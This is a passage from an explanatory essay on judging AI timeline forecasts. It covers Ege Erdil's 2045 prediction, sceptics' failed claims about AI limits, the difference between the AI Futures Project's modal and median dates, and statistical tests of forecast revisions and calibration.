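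Some of his own dates are also open to challenge. He predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't pick people up anywhere within part of a major American city before 2032, but Waymo was offering something very close to that in San Francisco by 2024. Whether he was wrong depends on how much it matters that staff can still remotely advise a car that gets stuck. Most of his predictions are about machines that move, so the breakthroughs of 2026, which came in mathematics and software, hardly affect them. His list is therefore a better guide to when robots will do housework than to when AI will do AI research.

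Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize after working at Epoch AI, predicted in 2025 that AI able to replace any remote worker would arrive in about 2045. He argued that deep learning had gained its major new abilities during an enormous increase in computing power, and that AI still lacked several abilities people use at work, such as staying on course through a long project. He thought computing power couldn't keep growing at that rate for long, so the missing abilities should arrive more slowly. He also doubted that AI could offset this slowdown by improving its own software, because researchers need computing power and data to test their ideas.

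Events in 2026 weakened the last part of his argument most. If METR is right that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, then AI can speed up research a lot before it can replace a remote worker. The part about long projects has held up better, since models still struggle with open-ended work. If they still do when spending on computing levels off, a date in the 2040s will look reasonable again. A forecaster who gave no chance of a large speed-up before 2030 would have to explain METR's finding, but one with a median of 2045 and a wide range could keep that forecast.

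Short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose timelines are better. Epoch AI compared predictions for 2025 from forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 and forecasters who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone can also predict next year's AI test scores well and still be wrong by decades about when AI will transform the economy.

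### Limits that didn't last

Sceptics have also been too sure of themselves. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no language model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably earn As on his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March.

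Kokotajlo describes the past decade of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He still takes two proposed limits seriously: current AI doesn't keep learning from experience as people do, and it needs far more examples than people do. People remember failed predictions of a limit more easily than limits that still hold, so we can't tell from a few famous cases how often sceptics are wrong.

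Simon and Minsky took early successes as a sign that the rest would follow quickly, while LeCun and Caplan took AI's failures at the time as a sign of what it couldn't soon do. Both mistakes come from giving too much weight to the latest machines. Correcting for overconfidence therefore means widening the range of dates in both directions, instead of just adding ten years.

### The most likely year and the median

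Defenders of short timelines have a good answer to the charge that they were sure about 2027. They gave 2027 only as the mode, the single most likely year, and a mode can be well before the median.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 14 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029, 9 percent in 2030 and 8 percent in 2031, with the other 45 percent covering later years and the chance that it never arrives. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 86 percent chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2031. The forecaster learns something if 2027 passes without the milestone, but that doesn't refute the forecast.

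The AI Futures Project also publishes a third figure, the date its model gives when every setting is at its median value. This can be quite different from the median of all the simulations. The newspapers that exaggerated the delay in the group's forecasts had compared this figure with the old mode. They also attributed it to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings.

The median time between two milestones can be much shorter than the gap between their median dates. Early in 2026, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was 2032 and his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, which makes the median for the two stages together longer than the sum of their separate medians. A reader who subtracted one date from the other would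 think he expected a much slower takeoff than he did.

The group's published ranges were also wide. In December 2025, Lifland's middle 80 percent range for an Automated Coder ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were much shorter, gave a 6 percent chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. But Lifland's 58-year range is also very hard to prove wrong.

Lifland told Filan that the scenario's title helped make people focus on the timing more than the group had expected. He and his colleagues had added a second ending partly because they worried that one ending would make them look too certain, but they didn't take the same precaution with the year.

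### Responsive or overconfident?

Within a year, the group moved its dates later, then earlier twice. A critic can argue that the forecasters change their dates too often to know what they're talking about. The forecasters can reply that they were following the evidence, as forecasters should.

The size of a revision means little without knowing how wide the forecaster's range was. Moving the median by four years is a small correction if the middle 80 percent spans 58 years, but a forecaster who had been 80 percent sure of a date between 2026 and 2028 would have been badly overconfident. By this standard, Lifland's revisions don't show that his ranges were too narrow.

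Probabilities for a fixed event allow a stricter test. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proved that if a forecaster responds correctly to evidence, then on average

sum of squared changes in p = fall in p(1 − p)

where p is the forecaster's probability. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, and zero when the forecaster is certain. Changes of mind should therefore bring the forecaster closer to certainty over time. Someone who keeps swinging back and forth without getting closer is probably overreacting.

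Kokotajlo's forecasts allow a rough version of this calculation. In January 2025 his median for AGI was 2027, which implies about a 50 percent chance by the end of that year. Early in 2026, Lifland put Kokotajlo's estimate of that chance at about 20 percent. In November the group's estimates of the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 ran from 35 to 65 percent. If Kokotajlo was back at 50 percent, his forecast had changed by 30 points twice. The squares of those changes add up to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, while his uncertainty hasn't fallen.

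The forecasts moved a lot without becoming more certain, but that doesn't prove the forecasters overreacted. The rule holds only on average, and a reasonable forecaster can receive strong evidence first in one direction and then in the other. The milestones also differ slightly, and the November figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Part of the first change came from correcting the model, which suggests that the earlier probability was too high given the evidence available at the time.

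The speed-up at Anthropic raises more doubt about the ranges, because Kokotajlo's settings had given it less than a 4 percent chance. A single surprise may be bad luck, since about one in 25 events given a 4 percent chance should happen, but this one concerned the quantity on which the takeoff forecast depends most.

### Scoring the forecasts

Telling bad luck from overconfidence requires counting the predictions that came true as well as the surprises. If a forecaster gives 80 percent ranges for twenty quantities, about sixteen results should fall inside them. If only ten do, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 300 attempts. This assumes that the results are independent, which they usually aren't in AI, because one better model can raise scores on a dozen tests at once. A fair assessment therefore needs several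 years of varied questions.

Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives on time will be only one result by which to judge the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If it arrives by then, the result favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1, but if it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by only 95 to 50, or just under 2 to 1. The sceptic is taking the bigger risk, although a reader who sees 2027 in a headline would probably think the opposite.

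Forecasters can gather evidence sooner by predicting intermediate steps. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited the public to do this for a second year. In the first year, the combined forecast overestimated how much the public would care about AI. But people who expect an explosion soon did about as well as people who expect to wait decades, so the results didn't favor either view.

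The most useful questions are those on which the two groups disagree. The groups could predict the share of research at a leading company that AI will complete without supervision by the end of 2027, how much new models will shorten the time to the next model, and whether the company's pace will have doubled again. Someone with Erdil's view should give low estimates for all three even if test scores keep rising. Each forecaster should publish a range and a best guess before the results come in.
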